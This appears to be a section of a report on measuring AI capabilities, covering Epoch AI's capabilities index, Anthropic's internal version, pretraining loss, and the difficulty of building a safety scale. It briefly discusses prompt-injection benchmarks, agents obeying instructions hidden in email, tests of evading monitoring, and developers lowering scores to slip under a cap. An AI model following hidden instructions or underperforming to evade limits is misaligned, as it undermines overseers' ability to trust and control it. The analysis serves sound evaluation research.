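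Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about ability. It also switched to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. In a table from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 has 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). Epoch AI puts progress since the first reasoning models, in September 2024, at 14 points a year, so GPT-5.2's 8-point interval covers about seven months of progress. The index is therefore much better for comparing models from different years than for choosing among current ones.

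### Anthropic's version

In April 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own index in its system cards. It uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which can cover abilities that public tests miss and which other developers can't train on. But outsiders can't rerun these benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic released the results only as a plot, so the values it uses are read off that plot.

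The two indices are easy to confuse because they share a name. A day after publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised its wording to distinguish the internal version from the public one. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and 147.1 on Epoch AI's. The difference is small, but 149 is above the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 148.5.

Anthropic used its index to test whether progress had sped up, and the result depended on where it split the data. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that splitting at Claude Opus 4.5 shows the rate rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Splitting at Opus 4.6, the next model, shows it rising from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The data include few models after that second split, so the higher rate depends largely on Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6 had two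 months earlier.

#### Ability and pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no benchmark tasks. Before a developer teaches a language model to solve problems or follow instructions, it trains the model to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual *i*th piece of text. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

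In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from the company's own code. The loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, a change that no saturated test would have shown.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's index.

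| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss have scores that differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability.

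Loss doesn't make results comparable either, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different texts and in different units. Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan would combine an index such as the ECI with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. The last two measure things that a scale of general ability can't.

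### What a single scale leaves out

The formula represents each model's ability with a single number. Suppose model P scores 80% on a coding test and 40% on an image test, and model Q scores 40% and 80%. With positive slopes, the model with more ability must do better on both tests, so no choice of values can reproduce these results. The best fit gives P and Q the same ability and predicts about 60% for both models on both tests.

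Milder versions of this occur in real data. Ho and colleagues' scale predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. But on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the scale accounted for 81% of the variation on average, so one number is a reasonable summary of general ability.

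One response is to use more dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test taker four ability scores, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single difficulty score can't express. But more dimensions need more data, and four scores may not give a model a single place in a ranking. Epoch AI instead publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

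#### Too little overlap

Linking can't compare two groups of benchmarks that have no models in common, because adding 10 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty in one group wouldn't change any predicted score. The software may still return a ranking. Ho and colleagues' method slightly favours values near zero, which helps the calculation when data are thin, but that preference would be the only basis for comparing unconnected groups.

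Weak links between benchmarks cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. As better models take these tests, the difficulty estimates change, which can also change the estimated abilities of older models. Epoch AI says that a model's ECI may shift slightly even without new tests of that model.

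#### Selective and repeated evidence

Selective reporting can also distort the scale. Suppose a model takes ten equally difficult tests, each with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point. It averages 50% on all ten but 62% on its best four. If its developer publishes only those four, its estimated ECI rises by ln(0.62/0.38)/0.1, or about 4.9 points, equivalent to about four months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI counters this by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards that publish results regardless of how well a model does. Neither approach helps with a model that outsiders can't access.

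Proliferation also biases the scale. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Similarly, if researchers publish five similar coding tests and one biology test, coding will count for more, even though nobody chose that weighting. Using results for individual questions could help, but many evaluators publish only averages.

Linked scales can also agree with other measures because they share a flaw. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that researchers design benchmarks around the models they have, which may explain the agreement.

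Even when an acceleration on the scale is real, the scale doesn't show what caused it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, argues that the ECI's faster rise from 2024 came from a change in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models sped up separately in late 2025. On this view, each company may have had one jump when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data are sparse, but making this comparison requires a scale that covers both companies' models over several years, which no single benchmark provides.

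### Why this doesn't produce a safety scale

Benchmarks can be linked on a common scale only if their scores all tend to rise with the same underlying quality. It isn't clear that such a quality exists for safety. An agent may refuse every criminal request and still obey instructions hidden in an email. Averaging the scores makes the problem worse, because a good result on one risk would offset a bad result on another, while an attacker can target the weaker area.

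Scores on many safety benchmarks rise together, but Ren and colleagues found in their work on safetywashing that they often rise with general ability. Linking those tests would mostly produce another scale of general ability, labeled as a measure of safety.

The available scores are also poorly suited to comparison across benchmarks. None of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested would meet Epoch AI's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90%, because eleven scored close to zero on InjecAgent and the twelfth had no result on AgentHarm.

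Epoch AI has an index for one area of risk, the Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an earlier version that used about fifteen, mostly tests of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A high score means that a model could do more damage in the wrong hands, but it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it. The index also doesn't include a score below which a developer could rule out serious harm.

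#### Linking two tests of the same weakness

Linking is more promising for a single, narrow safety property. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure resistance to hidden instructions, and Chen and colleagues ran both on the same four models. No InjecAgent attack succeeded against GLM-5.1, so that model has no exact place on the scale. The other three can link the two benchmarks, with vulnerability in place of ability and both slopes set to 1.

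| Model | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 2.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 3.6% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 3.2% | 2.7 |

InjecAgent's attacks are on average about 2.4 units harder to carry out than AgentDojo's, so a model with an attack success rate of 10% on InjecAgent should have a rate of about 55% on AgentDojo. That model would probably be more vulnerable than one with a rate of 40% on AgentDojo, even though its published rate is much lower.

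The estimate is rough because each InjecAgent score here rests on fewer than ten successful attacks, and it applies only to the attacks that Chen and colleagues used. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the change of wording raised GPT-4o's rate from 5.7% to 57.7%, an increase of 3.1 units, which is more than the difference between the two benchmarks. Linking safety tests is of little use unless evaluators also agree on how to run them.

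### Agreement on procedure

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* similarly calls for shared evaluation infrastructure for ability tests, so that models are scored under the same conditions. Evaluators can share software, a format for results, reporting rules, a whole benchmark, or the testing itself.

#### Software and formats

Inspect is free software that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. It divides a test into a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule, and it records each attempt. Evaluators who use the same Inspect test avoid many differences that arise when each team writes its own code. British and American government evaluators have used it, and outside researchers contribute tests to its public library, Inspect Evals.

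But two teams can use Inspect and still choose different prompts, attacks, scaffolds or spending limits. Moving an old test into shared software can also make its new scores incomparable with earlier ones, as happened with AgentDojo. Shared code spreads mistakes too, since everyone who relies on the library may misread the same ambiguous definition.

A common format for results is less ambitious, because evaluators can still use any software. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has proposed one called Every Eval Ever. It records who ran a test, which model they used, how they accessed it and which settings they chose, and it can include results on individual tasks. A reader who finds two different scores for one model could then see how the tests differed. Statisticians could also use the results on individual tasks to link benchmarks question by question, as exam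 boards do.

Almost none of the MMLU-Pro scores collected for *Evaluation Cards* came with enough detail to verify them. A reporting format also can't make two results comparable if the evaluators ran the test differently. If one team gave a model ten times as many tokens as another team did, readers could see the reason for the gap from a good record, but they still wouldn't know what the scores would have been with equal token limits.

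#### Reporting standards

Guidance can encourage evaluators to disclose these details and to make better choices. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on choosing automated benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. The International Network's guide covers many of the same topics, and both are voluntary. If evaluators followed them, readers would more often know how uncertain a score is and whether safeguards were on. But two developers could follow every recommendation and still publish results from entirely different tests.

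#### A shared safety benchmark

The industry group MLCommons has gone furthest towards a common safety grade. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. It has 24,000 prompts, half of which MLCommons keeps secret. Each model gets one of five grades. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe responses, and the other four depend on how the model compares with a reference system.

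MLCommons grades a model by comparing its rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference system, so results are comparable among models graded with the same version of the benchmark. A different reference system would change the grades. A model with 2% unsafe responses gets the middle grade, "Good", if the reference system also has 2%, because that grade covers 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate. If a later reference system had 0.5%, the same model would have four times the reference rate and would get the lowest grade, "Poor". MLCommons would have to regrade old models to keep a record of progress.

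AILuminate is also a single benchmark, so it doesn't make results from other benchmarks comparable. Version 1.0 tests chatbots with single messages, so it can't show whether an agent will follow a hidden instruction or break a rule to reach a target.

#### Joint tests by governments

When several evaluators test the same model together, they can find out how much their methods affect the results. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In 2025, members of the International Network held a joint exercise on agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, so it produced no ranking that a buyer could use.

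Joint tests can reveal a scoring error or a badly translated prompt that one team would miss. If each institute also runs its own tests on the same models, the results can be used to link scores across benchmarks. But joint tests take a lot of coordination, cover few models and may involve secret tasks. They can't keep up with every release, so most published results will continue to come from developers.

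### Would a common standard become a common target?

A shared test gives every developer the same thing to optimise, as SPEC found with matrix300. With several independent tests, a model tuned to one is more likely to do badly on another. Fragmentation therefore gives some unplanned protection against Goodhart's law.

This objection applies most strongly to a single fixed benchmark. It applies much less to shared software, formats and reporting rules, because developers can't train a model to do well on a file format. Everyone can agree to publish the spending limit and the scaffold without having to use the same questions.

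An index of many benchmarks is harder to game when models have scores on many of them. Suppose a developer trains specifically for one test and raises its model's score from 50% to 70%. With a slope of 0.1, that gain equals 8.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this test alone. The model's overall estimate rises by about 2 points if it has scores on four similar tests, but by only about 0.2 if it has scores on 41. A developer can still train for many popular benchmarks at once. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

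Maintainers can also replace a benchmark's questions and keep its scale. They can run a group of models on both old and new questions, use the results to estimate how difficult the new ones are, and retire the old ones before they stop being useful. Keeping questions secret also helps them stay useful for longer. Both measures cost money, and maintainers have to replace the old questions while these still separate the models, because a saturated test is a poor basis for placing new questions on the old scale.

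If governments or developers used a common measure as a limit, as Pachocki and Kaplan have discussed, a developer would gain from a low score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises the concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Under a cap on the ECI, a developer could instead lower its score by leaving out its best scaffold or testing the model with a small budget. Kaplan proposes that outside auditors work inside the companies to verify the measurements. They would need to check how hard the developer had tried to get a high score, as well as whether it had calculated the score correctly.
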